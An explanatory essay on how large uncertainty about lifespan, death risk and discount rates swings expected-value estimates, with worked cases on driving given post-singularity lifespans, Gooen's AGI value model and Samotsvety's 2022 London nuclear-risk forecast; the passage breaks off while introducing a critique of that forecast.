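# How orders-of-magnitude uncertainty about lifespan and survival odds changes expected-value calculations

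## How a chance of death is turned into lost years and money

An expected-value calculation about survival multiplies the value of each possible outcome, such as the years of life that follow, by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a patient has five years to live without an operation and twelve if it succeeds, with a 10% risk of dying during it. The expected value of the operation is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 0 = 10.8 years, against 5 years without it, so on this measure the operation is the better choice.

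Governments use this arithmetic to decide what a safety rule is worth. Individuals have used it to decide whether to drive, whether to leave a city under nuclear threat, and whether to pay for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival). Philosophers and economists have applied it to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and to human extinction. In a government safety analysis, the remaining years come from official statistics, which nobody disputes by much. In the other cases, the years at stake might be 40, 1,400 or 100,000, depending on what future medicine can do, and the probability may be little better than a guess. The result can then be wrong by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the error can reverse the advice.

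### The product and its units

For a small added risk of death, the calculation is a single product:

loss = added probability of death × remaining years × value per year

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis, introduced the unit to compare everyday risks. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives a 20-year-old American a 0.0714% chance of dying before turning 21, which is 714 micromorts, or about two a day. At 80, the risk is about 126 micromorts a day.

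The remaining years are a person's life expectancy, which is the average number of further years that people of that age live. To account for health as well as length of life, analysts use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They weight each year by the person's health, with 1 for full health, so ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs.

To put a monetary value on a chance of death, US agencies start from the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay to avert risks that add up to one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example. If 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million in total and could expect one fewer death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. This figure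 doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death. EPA has in mind small risk reductions, up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and the figure becomes less informative the further a case lies from that range.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million per statistical life for 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation (DOT)'s *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At either value, avoiding one micromort is worth about $14.

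Agencies do not always put a money value on health effects. In January 2026, EPA said in an action on air pollution standards that it would no longer do so for certain health effects of ozone and small particles, citing uncertainties in the estimates, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). But when an agency adds up benefits in dollars to compare them with costs, a benefit without a money value counts as zero, which is a far more definite claim than saying its value is uncertain.

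To get from a life to a year of life, Kearsley divides the $14.1 million by the remaining years of a 40-year-old. On the life tables for 2023 there are 40.7 of them. But HHS also applies a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later years count for less than earlier ones. At 3% the 40.7 years shrink to 23.1, and each is worth $611,000. At 7% they shrink to 13.7, and each is worth $1.03 million. The higher rate makes a year look dearer only because the same total has fewer years to cover. Without any discounting, the division gives about $346,000 a year. (HHS does the same for QALYs: the 40-year-old has 33.6 of them left, or 19.5 after discounting at 3%, which makes $726,000 each.)

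A 40-year-old who accepts one micromort therefore loses, on average, a millionth of 40.7 years, or 21 minutes. At $346,000 a year, that time is worth $14.10. This is a millionth of the value of a statistical life by construction, so the formula adds nothing until the number of remaining years changes. With 1,400 remaining years at the same price per year, the average loss is half a day, worth $485. With 100,000 years, it is 36 days, worth about $34,600.

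This extension is much less well supported than the figure it started from. The people whose choices lie behind the $14.1 million expected to live a few more decades, so we can't infer from those choices what they would pay to protect their nine-hundredth year. An extra year may well add less value the longer the life already is. Discounting has an even larger effect. At 3% a year, it nearly eliminates the difference between a life expectancy of 1,400 years and one of 100,000 years, since both come to between 32 and 34 discounted years. The $611,000 is a value per discounted year, so multiplying it by undiscounted millennia is a mistake that nearly doubles the answer.

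### From an annual death risk to a lifespan

Figures such as 1,400 years usually come from a formula that assumes a person faces the same probability m of dying every year. The chance of living through n years is then (1 − m)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for every n from 1 upward gives the average number of full years lived, (1 − m)/m, which is close to 1/m when m is small. An annual death risk of 0.1% therefore corresponds to an average lifespan of about 1,000 years, 0.07% to about 1,400, and 0.01% to about 10,000.

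When annual survival rates are close to 100%, small differences between them make large differences in lifespan that are easy to miss. At a constant rate of 99.90%, ten in 10,000 people die each year and the average lifespan is about 1,000 years. At 99.99%, one in 10,000 dies each year and the average is ten times longer, about 10,000 years. At 99.999%, it is about 100,000 years.

Lifespans also vary widely around the average. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, about a tenth of people die within the first 105 years and half within 693, while about 5% live past 3,000. Those who reach their thousandth birthday can expect to live another thousand years on average, because the risk of death does not rise with age.

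Several writers have used the formula to estimate how long people would live without ageing. Discover's *If You Never Aged, How Long Would You Live?* gives an average of 1,743 years for American adults who die only in accidents, since their risk of a fatal accident is 1 in 1,743 a year. At a nine-year-old's accident risk, about 1 in 10,000 a year, the average would be 10,000 years. In the same article, the demographer James Vaupel points out that about 37% of people would live longer than 10,000 years, and that this group would reach 20,000 on average. *Mortality Stats* (2011), on the University of Illinois question-and-answer site Physics Van, gives an estimate close to the adult figure, about 1,600 years, based on 60 accidental deaths per 100,000 people a year.

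*Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* uses Swiss death rates to calculate the median lifespan, the age by which half of people would have died, if the risk of death stayed constant. The median would be 1,992 years if the risk stayed at its level at age 20, and 10,395 years if it stayed at its level at age 8. Under a constant risk the averages are higher, about 2,900 and 15,000 years. These figures are not forecasts, since the paper argues that mutations in the body's cells limit human lifespan.

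These estimates all use the same kind of calculation and differ mainly in whose death rate goes into it. On the 2024 figures of Arias and colleagues, a 20-year-old man's risk of death corresponds to a life of about 970 years, a 20-year-old woman's to 2,600, and a ten-year-old's to 10,200. The choice of which deaths to count can also matter a good deal. Motherboard's *how long could humans live if all diseases were cured* reports an average of 8,938 years, from the statistics website Polstats, for a world where only accidents and injuries kill. If Polstats used the 1/m rule, its death rate was about 11 per 100,000 people a year, less than a fifth of the rate Physics Van used for what sounds like the same question.

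*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes an average lifespan of 1,400 years in an argument about when to launch superintelligence. The figure comes from the annual death risk of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07%, and is near the low end of the published range. None of the published averages is close to 100,000 years. That would require an annual death risk of 1 in 100,000, roughly a tenth of the risk at the safest age in the American tables. Anyone who uses 100,000 years is therefore assuming that technology will prevent most accidents and killings as well as disease and ageing.

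### Where the formula fails

The formula 1/m gives lifespan only if m stays constant, but m changes over a human life. The table compares the formula's answer with the life expectancy that Arias and colleagues calculate from the full set of death rates.

| Age | Annual death risk | 1/m, in years | Remaining life expectancy, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0098% | 10,200 | 69.5 |
| 20 | 0.0714% | 1,400 | 59.7 |
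| 40 | 0.219% | 457 | 41.0 |
| 60 | 0.878% | 114 | 23.6 |
| 80 | 4.62% | 22 | 9.4 |

At 40, the formula 1/m is too high by a factor of eleven because it ignores ageing. Between 60 and 90, the risk of death grows by nearly 10% with each year of age, so a tiny risk today doesn't imply a tiny risk in fifty years. Anyone who uses 1/m for a living person is therefore assuming that the person's risk of death won't rise with age.

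Death rates also change from year to year, but the right-hand column is calculated as if people lived their whole lives under the death rates of 2024. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, in *Escape Velocity* (2004), called the underlying survival curve "a purely artificial construction" and raised the possibility that medicine could lower death rates at every age fast enough for people's remaining life expectancy to grow as they got older. On the American figures, the threshold for people between 60 and 90 is a sustained fall of about 9% a year, the pace at which each year's medical progress would cancel the added risk of being a year older.

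A risk that falls later on can defeat the formula in either direction. Imagine a person who runs a 1% risk of death each year for thirty years and 0.01% a year from then on. Putting today's risk into 1/m gives 100 years, and putting in the later one gives 10,000. The correct average is about 7,400, because there is a 74% chance of getting through the dangerous thirty years, and nearly all of the expected life lies beyond them. In such a case the person's prospects depend chiefly on surviving the next few decades. (If m is itself uncertain there is a further trap, since the average of 1/m is not one divided by the average of m.)

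Life tables also leave out the risk of unprecedented catastrophes, which matters more as the assumed lifespan grows. They record deaths in an actual year, and no year on record includes a nuclear war between great powers or a pandemic that killed most of humanity. Suppose medicine and good engineering reduce a person's own risk of death to 0.01% a year, but a catastrophe that would kill everyone has a probability of 0.1% a year. The total risk is then about 0.11% a year, so the expected lifespan is about 900 years instead of 10,000, and further progress against accidents would hardly lengthen it.

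Shared risks also produce a different pattern of deaths. If a million people each face an independent 0.1% risk of dying each year, about a thousand die every year. If the 0.1% is instead the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, nobody dies of it in almost every year, and everybody dies in the year it happens. The expected loss of years for those now alive is the same in both cases, so a calculation that counts only their years gives the same result for both. The difference is very large for anyone who also cares whether humanity continues.

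### Counting errors in factors of ten

The loss is a product, so an error in any factor changes it proportionally. If the probability is ten times too high, the loss is too. Two tenfold errors make a hundredfold error if they are in the same direction and cancel if they are in opposite directions. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the uncertainty in the loss, measured in orders of magnitude, is at most the sum of the uncertainties in its factors.

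HHS allows a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million for the value of a statistical life, which is a factor of 3.3, or half an order of magnitude. Its central figure differs from DOT's by less than 1%. A lifespan that might be anything from 40 to 100,000 years covers 3.4 orders of magnitude. If the probability might also be ten times too high or too low, that adds two more, and the loss could lie anywhere in a range of more than five orders of magnitude. Improving the dollar figure would make almost no difference to such an estimate.

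A calculation with a wide range of possible answers can still be useful, because a decision depends only on which side of a threshold the answer falls. Suppose someone offers a 40-year-old $100 to take on one micromort. With 40.7 remaining years valued at $346,000 each, the expected loss is $14.10, so the person should accept. They should still accept if the risk, the remaining years and the value per year are each 10% higher, which makes the loss $18.77, or if HHS's highest value of a statistical life is used, which makes it $21.50. But they should refuse if the true risk is ten micromorts, which makes the loss $141, or if the risk is one micromort and they have 1,400 years to lose, which makes it $485.

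The recommended choice changes at about 290 remaining years, the break-even lifespan. A 10% error could change the recommendation only for someone whose figures were already close to break-even. For everyone else, it depends on whether a 40-year-old today can reasonably expect to live more than 290 more years, and on whether the risk really is one micromort. We can also ask which plausible change of input would reverse the advice about driving, cryonics, superintelligence and extinction, where the sums are larger and the inputs less certain.

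## Driving a car when one expects a very long life

The risk of driving is well known. Traffic kills about one person in the United States for every 100 million miles vehicles travel, and the government updates the rate several times a year. The number of years a driver would lose by dying is much less certain. Adam Zerner, a web programmer, argued in *How much should we value life?* (2021) that a young person should expect to live tens of thousands more years, which would make the expected loss from driving far greater than people suppose. He wrote the post for LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and warned that much of the mathematics was rough.

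### Four inputs and three answers

The argument depends on the singularity, meaning here the arrival of superintelligence and the upheaval that would follow. If it goes well, Zerner expects it to end ageing and most other causes of death. He therefore multiplies four numbers: the chance of living to the singularity, the chance that it is good, the years a person would live after it, and the value of each of those years. His first answers give

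0.9 × 0.6 × 100,000 years × $500,000 = $27 billion.

He compares this with a usual value of about $10 million, which is what 50 years come to at $200,000 each.

Zerner reaches the 90% through a series of rough adjustments. He estimates a 50% chance that superintelligence will exist by 2060, when someone who was 30 in 2021 would be about 70, so he starts with a 50% chance of that person seeing it. Living to 85 would give them another 15 years, so he raises the chance to 60%. He raises it to 70% if medicine improves modestly and people reach 100, and to 90% if progress speeds up and they reach 150.

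He then raises objections in the voice of Professor Quirrell, a cynical character from Harry Potter fan fiction. Quirrell objects that humanity may destroy itself first, so Zerner looks up estimates of that risk. The estimates for this century run from about 1%, from the philosopher William MacAskill, to 20%, the top of a range that Bostrom called fairly typical. In another paper, Bostrom had written that any estimate below 25% would be misguided, though without limiting the claim to one century. Zerner settles on 30%, adds the 10% chance of an ordinary death, and is left with a 60% chance of reaching the singularity. He also cuts the chance of a good outcome to 40%, because it may be harder than experts think to make a superintelligence do what people want.

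| Estimate | Alive at the singularity | It goes well | Years afterwards | Expected years | Value per year | Value of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 60% | 100,000 | 54,000 | $500,000 | $27 billion |
| Revised | 60% | 40% | 100,000 | 24,000 | $500,000 | $12 billion |
| Quirrell's | 10% | 10% | 10,000 | 100 | $1 million | $100 million |

The pessimist Quirrell's answer is ten times the usual $10 million, but this is weaker support for the conclusion than it seems, because he is pessimistic about only three of the inputs. His expected 100 years are twice the ordinary 50, and the remaining factor of five comes from valuing each year at $1 million instead of $200,000. At Zerner's own value of $500,000 per year, the pessimist's life would be worth $50 million.

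Zerner also claims a wide margin for error, since $27 billion could be a hundred times too high and still be more than ten times the usual value. That is true, but a few cautious inputs can eliminate the margin. With Quirrell's two probabilities, Zerner's price per year, and the 1,400-year lifespan that Bostrom assumes, the expected gain is 14 years, worth $7 million, which is less than the value of an ordinary remaining life.

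### The surveys behind the probabilities

Zerner based his date for superintelligence mainly on a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out between 2012 and 2014. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Zerner's calculation uses 2060, a date from the blogger Tim Urban, who added a guess of 20 years for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. As further support, Zerner cited a 2016 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years.

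These surveys are now old, and researchers' expectations have changed. The research group AI Impacts, which has repeated the 2016 survey, asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 in the latest round. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026, but the 1,580 respondents had answered in December 2024. When they were asked a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, their date was 2098. The change in wording moved the date by 56 years, about three times as far as it had moved over eight years of progress in AI.

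Zerner again used Müller and Bostrom's survey to estimate the chance of a good outcome. Respondents gave an average probability of 52% to a good or extremely good result and 31% to a bad or extremely bad one. He dropped the neutral answers, divided 52 by 83, and rounded the resulting 63% down to 60%. A recent poll gives almost the same ratio. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 about AI's long-run effect on humanity, and 48.5% expected a good effect and about 29% a bad one. The poll is small, and it measures the share of researchers who expected each outcome, whereas the older survey averaged respondents' probabilities. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 10%, up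 from 5% a year earlier, as Portfolio reports.

Using newer surveys could not raise Zerner's answer by much. Even certainty about both survival and a good outcome would raise it only from $27 billion to $50 billion. Lower probabilities could reduce it by a much larger factor, but none of these surveys points to a tenfold cut.

The 100,000-year lifespan has the least evidence behind it of any input and the most influence on the answer. Zerner searched for expert estimates of how long people would live after the singularity and found none. He considered figures from 100 years to a trillion, and chose 100,000 for the time being because he wanted to be conservative. With Bostrom's 1,400 years, the first estimate falls from $27 billion to $378 million.

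### The cost of a mile

To apply the result to driving, Zerner rounds the value of life to $10 billion. This lies between his revised $12 billion and the $8.4 billion that remains if cryonics has a 30% chance of restoring the lost years. He takes the risk of death as one in 100 million per mile, and the cost of a mile is the product of the two:

$10,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = $100.

Zerner wrote $10 a mile instead of $100, and no commenter on the post corrected him. He then assumed that a careful driver runs a quarter of the average risk, which reduced the cost to $2.50 a mile, or $25 for a ten-mile trip. He thought this was close to the price of an Uber and "starting to seem reasonable". The correct figures are $25 a mile and $250 for the trip. In a later reply to a commenter, he gave $0.25 a mile for a life worth $1 billion, which should be $2.50.

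The missing zero had a larger effect than most of the adjustments Zerner discusses at length. It lowered the estimated cost of driving by a factor of ten, which made an occasional trip look acceptable. His second thoughts about extinction and the difficulty of controlling AI changed the value of life by a factor of 2.25, and cryonics changed it by a factor of 1.4.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to miss because nobody has an intuition for how many dollars to assign to the risk of driving a mile when a person has 24,000 years to lose. Ten dollars and a hundred dollars sound equally absurd. A tenfold error in an everyday price, such as petrol at $35 a gallon, would be obvious.

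Calculating the cost per mile a second way would have exposed the error. Zerner says at the start of his post that driving costs about $250 a year in risk if life is worth $10 million. If life is worth $10 billion, a thousand times more, the cost must be $250,000 a year. Someone would have to drive 100,000 miles a year to reach that total at $2.50 a mile, but only 10,000 at $25 a mile, which is close to the annual number of vehicle miles per person in the United States.

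The death rate needs little correction. In *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, the federal road-safety agency NHTSA estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The full-year rate will probably be higher, because the early months are usually the safest. In 2014, for example, the rate rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*.

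These rates include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, so a driver's own risk per mile is somewhat lower. Zerner puts a careful driver's risk at only a quarter of the average, based on a ratio of 2.5 deaths without alcohol to every one with it. But removing every death that involves alcohol would still leave 71% of the risk, so the rest of the reduction is a guess about careful driving in general.

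His other example is Covid, and here his arithmetic is right. A microcovid is a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, and Zerner puts the chance that an infection kills a healthy, vaccinated 30-year-old at 0.004%. One microcovid is then a 4 in 100 billion chance of death, which costs $0.40 at $10 billion per life. He counts an indoor restaurant meal as 1,000 microcovids, or $400.

| Value of life | A mile at 1 death per 100 million miles | A mile at the 2025 US rate | A mile at a quarter of the 2025 rate | A meal indoors |
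|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.03 | $0.40 |
| $100 million | $1.00 | $1.10 | $0.28 | $4 |
| $10 billion | $100 | $110 | $27.50 | $400 |
| $27 billion | $270 | $297 | $74 | $1,080 |

On these numbers, a meal carries the same risk of death as about four miles of average driving. The slip made it seem as dangerous as 40 miles. Zerner thought the meal was clearly not worth $400, but was inclined to accept a careful ten-mile drive that carried more than half the meal's risk.

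At the usual value of life, the risk of death adds little to the cost of driving, but at $10 billion it adds $110 a mile. Driving 10,000 miles a year would then cost $1.1 million, more than nearly anyone earns. One commenter objected that the dollar value he placed on his life depended heavily on his wealth. He might pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, but he would not pay the same sum to avoid a 0.01% chance, even if his life would be a hundred times longer, since it might bankrupt him. Zerner replied that the enormous value of life after the singularity would outweigh this effect.

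The commenter has a point, because the $10 million is an estimate of what people will pay, and people can't pay more than they have. A longer life also raises the value of avoiding every risk of death by the same factor, which is a reason to spend more on safety in general but doesn't make driving worse compared with other risks. Someone with a fixed amount to spend should still start with whatever reduces their risk of death most per dollar, which might be a safer car or a blood-pressure test. Taking a taxi would help very little, since passengers die in crashes too.

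At the 2025 rate, driving 10,000 miles a year carries a risk of 110 micromorts, which is less than a 20-year-old's total risk of death over two months. Over 35 years, the driving risk adds up to about a 0.4% chance of dying. In Zerner's revised estimate, a person has a 40% chance of dying before the singularity, and giving up driving would lower that by less than half a percentage point.

### Discounting the later years

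The main objection in the comments was about the assumed lifespan. One reader saw little point in analysing the other inputs so carefully when the lifespan "could easily vary by ten orders of magnitude". He argued that a lifespan of 100 trillion years might be physically possible, and that choosing it would justify almost any precaution. Under Zerner's first estimate, that lifespan would raise the cost of driving one mile to $270 billion. The reader doubted that anyone really values their future in this way. He thought people discount later years exponentially, which keeps the total value finite even for an endless life, and that including this discount would make the result much more stable.

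The mathematics supports him on the last point. Suppose the weight a person gives to a year falls at a constant rate δ, so that a year of life t years from now counts as e^(−δt) of a year today. Adding up the weights over a life of T more years gives

discounted years = (1 − e^(−δT))/δ.

This is close to T when δT is small, so discounting hardly matters, and it approaches 1/δ as δT grows. At a discount rate of 3% a year, even an endless life counts as only 33 years. At 0.1% a year, 40 years count as 39, 1,400 years as 753, and an endless life as 1,000.

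This version assumes that the person lives exactly T years. If they instead face a constant annual death risk m, the chance of being alive after t years is approximately e^(−mt). Each future year then has the weight e^(−δt) × e^(−mt), and the total is

discounted years = 1/(δ + m).

A discount rate therefore has the same effect on the total as an extra risk of death, and the larger of the two mostly determines that total. At a 3% discount rate, reducing the death risk from 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 100,000 makes almost no difference. At 0.1%, the same improvement raises the discounted years from 583 to 990. With no discounting, it raises them from 1,400 to 100,000.

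The next table applies this to Zerner's first estimate, which gives a 90% chance of reaching the singularity, a 60% chance that it is good, and 100,000 years of life afterwards, each valued at $500,000. The table assumes that those years begin after a 40-year wait and discounts them for that wait too. The last column uses the round figure of one death per 100 million miles.

| Discount rate | Years an endless life counts as | Value of the years after the singularity | Cost of a mile |
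|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | $27 billion | $270 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $2.7 billion | $27 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $259 million | $2.59 |
| 1% | 100 | $18 million | $0.18 |
| 3% | 33 | $2.7 million | $0.03 |

At a 3% discount rate, the millennia after the singularity are worth $2.7 million, less than the $10 million usually put on an ordinary life, so the usual advice about driving applies. (Adjusting the price per year so that an ordinary life is still worth $10 million after discounting nearly doubles the $2.7 million, but the result is still below $10 million.) Discounting removes most of the sensitivity to lifespan, but the answer now depends on the discount rate, and changes by a factor of about 1,000 between 0.01% and 3%.

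The result is more stable only if there are better grounds for choosing a discount rate than for choosing a lifespan. The 3% and 7% rates in government analyses don't provide those grounds, because they come from returns on savings and investments. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in 2060 because it can earn interest, but a year of life can't, so a personal discount rate needs some other justification.

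### Gooen's simulation

In 2018, three years before Zerner's post, Ozzie Gooen found the same sensitivity in a more elaborate model. He built the model in Guesstimate, an online tool he had created for calculations with uncertain inputs. The user enters a range for each input, and the program repeatedly draws a random value from every range and calculates the result, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Gooen estimated what artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, would be worth to a completely selfish person. He counted only that person's QALYs, and only in futures where a single AGI comes to dominate the world.

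The model's 90% range was about −300 to 1,600 QALYs. The negative end comes from futures in which the AGI keeps people alive in misery. Zerner counted such futures as zero because he assumed nobody would have to go on living in them. A commenter's question later made him less sure of this.

Gooen and Zerner also disagreed greatly about the odds. In Gooen's model, a given person had about a 0.25% chance of living indefinitely in a good future, about a 0.16% chance of doing so in a bad one, and otherwise died. Zerner's first estimate of a good outcome, 54%, is more than 200 times higher than Gooen's. Neither figure comes from data, and they don't measure quite the same thing, since Gooen assumed AGI would arrive and Zerner did not. But a gap this large shows how unreliable the 54% is, even though it began with a survey of experts.

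The discount rate was among the most influential inputs and kept the total down, which surprised Gooen, who had expected an enormous total. He used hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of later years falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. In the standard form, a year t years away has weight 1/(1 + kt), and a life of T years counts as ln(1 + kT)/k years. This total grows without limit, but very slowly. With k at 3%, 100,000 years count as 267 years and 100 trillion years count as 958, so a life a billion times longer is worth less than four times as much.

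Over such long periods, even a tiny rate matters. At k = 10⁻⁸, a trillion years count as about 920 million, less than a thousandth as many. Gooen calculated that the rate in his model would have to be below 10⁻¹³ to change the result by less than 20%.

Gooen later added a note that changes suggested in the comments had made the model and its conclusions somewhat outdated. One important change was to the lifespan, because he had assumed that the universe would last 6 billion years and then learned that useful computation might be possible for 10²⁵⁰⁰ years. The other was to the discount rate, following an argument about whether a rational person should discount their own future at all.

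### Whether to discount one's own future

Zerner accepted that he had left out something crucial, and said it might even decide the whole question. He agreed that people do discount their futures, but didn't see why they should. He found no reason to give himself at 100 less weight than himself at 28, and he thought he would be just as conscious and real even after 100,000 years. He was less sure about lives of trillions of years, where some discounting began to seem right to him, but he admitted he couldn't explain why it should begin there and not at 100,000.

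His commenter replied that people cannot choose what they value by deciding what they ought to value. He suggested thinking of one's future selves as other people. Hardly anyone cares about strangers as much as about themselves, and a philosophical argument won't change that. Similarly, a person may be convinced that discounting is wrong and still care less about a self in the distant future. A calculation without discounting would then misrepresent that person's preferences.

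Zerner answered with the example of a teenager who cares only about having fun now. Most people would say that the teenager is making a mistake, not that he simply has different values, and someone who dismisses what happens in 10,000 years may be making the same mistake. The commenter agreed that values change with age, but said that this gives the later ones no authority over the earlier ones. He regretted having studied so much as a teenager on the advice of mature adults. By the end, Zerner leaned towards a little discounting and asked how much would be right, but the discussion never produced a rate.

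Gooen gave a different reason for discounting. People change over time, so someone who cares about their near future because they will still be much the same may care less about a distant future in which they will be very different. This is more persuasive than mere impatience because the discount accounts for something specific. But it doesn't obviously support a constant rate. One of Gooen's readers pointed out that a superintelligence could probably prevent the changes that would make people care less about their later selves, which would remove the reason for discounting in the very futures where discounting matters most.

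Raising the discount rate δ because the person may not live to enjoy the later years would count that risk twice. The calculation already includes it in the death risk m and in the probabilities of reaching the singularity and of the singularity going well.

One way to test a discount rate is to work out which gambles a person using it should accept. Suppose a person can have 50 more years for certain, or take a gamble that ends either in immediate death or in a very long life of the same quality. At 3% a year, 50 years count as 26 and an endless life as 33, so the person should take the gamble only if the chance of living forever is above 78%. At 0.1%, that threshold falls to about 5%. With no discounting and 100,000 years to win, it falls to 1 in 2,000, which means the person should accept up to a 99.95% chance of immediate death.

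Very few people would take that last gamble, which suggests that they don't give distant years full value. But they might refuse it without discounting time, either because they think each extra year adds less to an already long life or because they dislike staking everything on a small chance. Many people would also accept a 70% chance of living forever, which they should turn down at a 3% discount rate. For someone with both reactions, the rate should be between zero and 3%, and within that range a mile of driving can still cost anywhere from three cents to $270.

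A person who is unsure which discount rate to use might average over several. Gooen's readers pushed him toward this, arguing that he shouldn't be completely certain about discounting when most people, on reflection, don't endorse caring less about the future merely because it is later. He agreed that there was at least a 1% chance that a rational selfish person would accept a rate of 10⁻¹³ or lower. When he included this in a new version of the model, the expected value rose from 420 QALYs to 100 million.

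The jump happens because the average depends mostly on the lowest discount rate in it. With the exponential formula, a 99% chance that the right rate is 3% and a 1% chance that it is 0.001% give an endless life an average of 1,033 discounted years, of which 1,000 come from the 1% chance. In Gooen's model the effect was far larger. At one death per 100 million miles, the average loss per mile is about two minutes of life if a death loses 420 QALYs, and a year if it loses 100 million. Both figures assume that AGI arrives. A 1% doubt about how much a person should care about their distant future accounts for the whole change from minutes to a year, without any new evidence about roads, medicine or AI.

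## Leaving London during the nuclear scare of 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people in London wondered whether to leave. The answer depended on the probability of a nuclear attack on the city, which couldn't be estimated from statistics the way the risk of driving a mile can be estimated from annual American road deaths.

In March, Samotsvety (2022), a group that had won the first two seasons of the forecasting competition CSET-Foretell, estimated a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear explosion within the next month. Eight forecasters, five of them members of the group, produced a combined estimate of 24 micromorts, and the group advised people not to leave major cities.

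### Four questions and eight forecasters

The forecasters divided the problem into four questions, each of which assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened.

| Event | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| A nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia kills someone within a month | 0.067% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% |
| An informed person has not managed to get out beforehand | 25% |
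| That person dies | 78% |

Multiplying the four gives

0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.0000235,

or about 24 micromorts. This is the risk for someone who follows the news and would leave if the war got worse. For a person who would stay whatever happened, the 25% becomes 100% and the risk is about 94 micromorts.

Nuño Sempere, one of the forecasters, estimated the first step using Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if an event has not happened in n years, its chance of happening in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Counting from 1953, he got 1 in 71 a year, or 0.12% a month. He halved this to 0.059% because he thinks the rule tends to overestimate, and the result was close to the group's 0.067%. The halving was a judgement, and there was even less history to go on for the second step, since there has never been a nuclear exchange that could have spread to London.

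Samotsvety combined the forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which for n forecasts is the nth root of the product of the odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), which is almost the same as p when p is very small. If one forecaster thinks an event has a 1 in 100 chance and another thinks 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean is about 1 in 1,000, halfway between them in orders of magnitude. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, because it depends almost entirely on the higher forecast.

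A single forecast near zero can greatly lower a geometric mean, so the group left out the most extreme answers at each end. The remaining forecasts ranged from 7 to 61 micromorts. Including the extremes would have lowered the combined risk from 24 micromorts to 3.1, a factor of nearly eight.

The forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts, a ratio of about a million. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is between a sixth of a second and about two days of lost life. Samotsvety described the range as under a minute to about two days, which suggests a spread of only a little over three orders of magnitude.

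### From micromorts to hours

At 24 micromorts, someone with 50 years left loses on average

24/1,000,000 × 50 years = 0.0012 years,

which is ten and a half hours. The newsletter version of the forecast, *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022), compares this with working time: about 6% of a month at 40 hours a week. The group expected leaving to cost more than that in lost work and inconvenience, so it recommended staying. (The comparison applies no discount to later years.)

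The risk was about the same as the risk of dying while driving 2,200 miles in the United States, or a 40-year-old American's ordinary risk of dying over four days. Suppose a person would lose 100 hours by leaving London for a month. If they have 50 years left to live, leaving is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 230 micromorts, nearly ten times the group's estimate. The estimate could therefore have been several times too low without changing the advice.

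The case for staying had a similar margin for error in the lifespan, but some of the lifespans considered earlier exceed that margin. At a risk of 24 micromorts, the break-even lifespan is about 475 years. Someone with 1,400 years left would lose 12 days of life on average by staying, and someone with 10,000 would lose 88 days. The second person should leave even if a month away from London were worth nothing, because they would lose only 30 days by leaving.

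Both of these figures assume that a person who leaves London before the bomb falls will live as long, and as well, as if there had been no war. Samotsvety noted in a footnote that one could adjust the 50 years for life expectancy and quality of life after a nuclear exchange. If the person could expect only the equivalent of 25 good years, the expected loss from staying would be five hours instead of ten.

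The adjustment matters much more for the longer lifespans. A nuclear war could delay the medical technology they depend on by decades, or prevent it altogether. Using 10,000 years here assumes that survivors would still have that long to live after London was destroyed. The 12 days and 88 days are therefore better treated as upper limits for those two lifespans.

### Scoblic's critique

Two weeks after the forecast, J. Peter Scoblic (2022) put the risk at about 370 micromorts in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*. He studies nuclear weapons and forecasting at the think tank New America, and had worked for a US Senate committee on approving an arms-control treaty. His estimate was about 15 times the group's, a difference he described as an order of magnitude.

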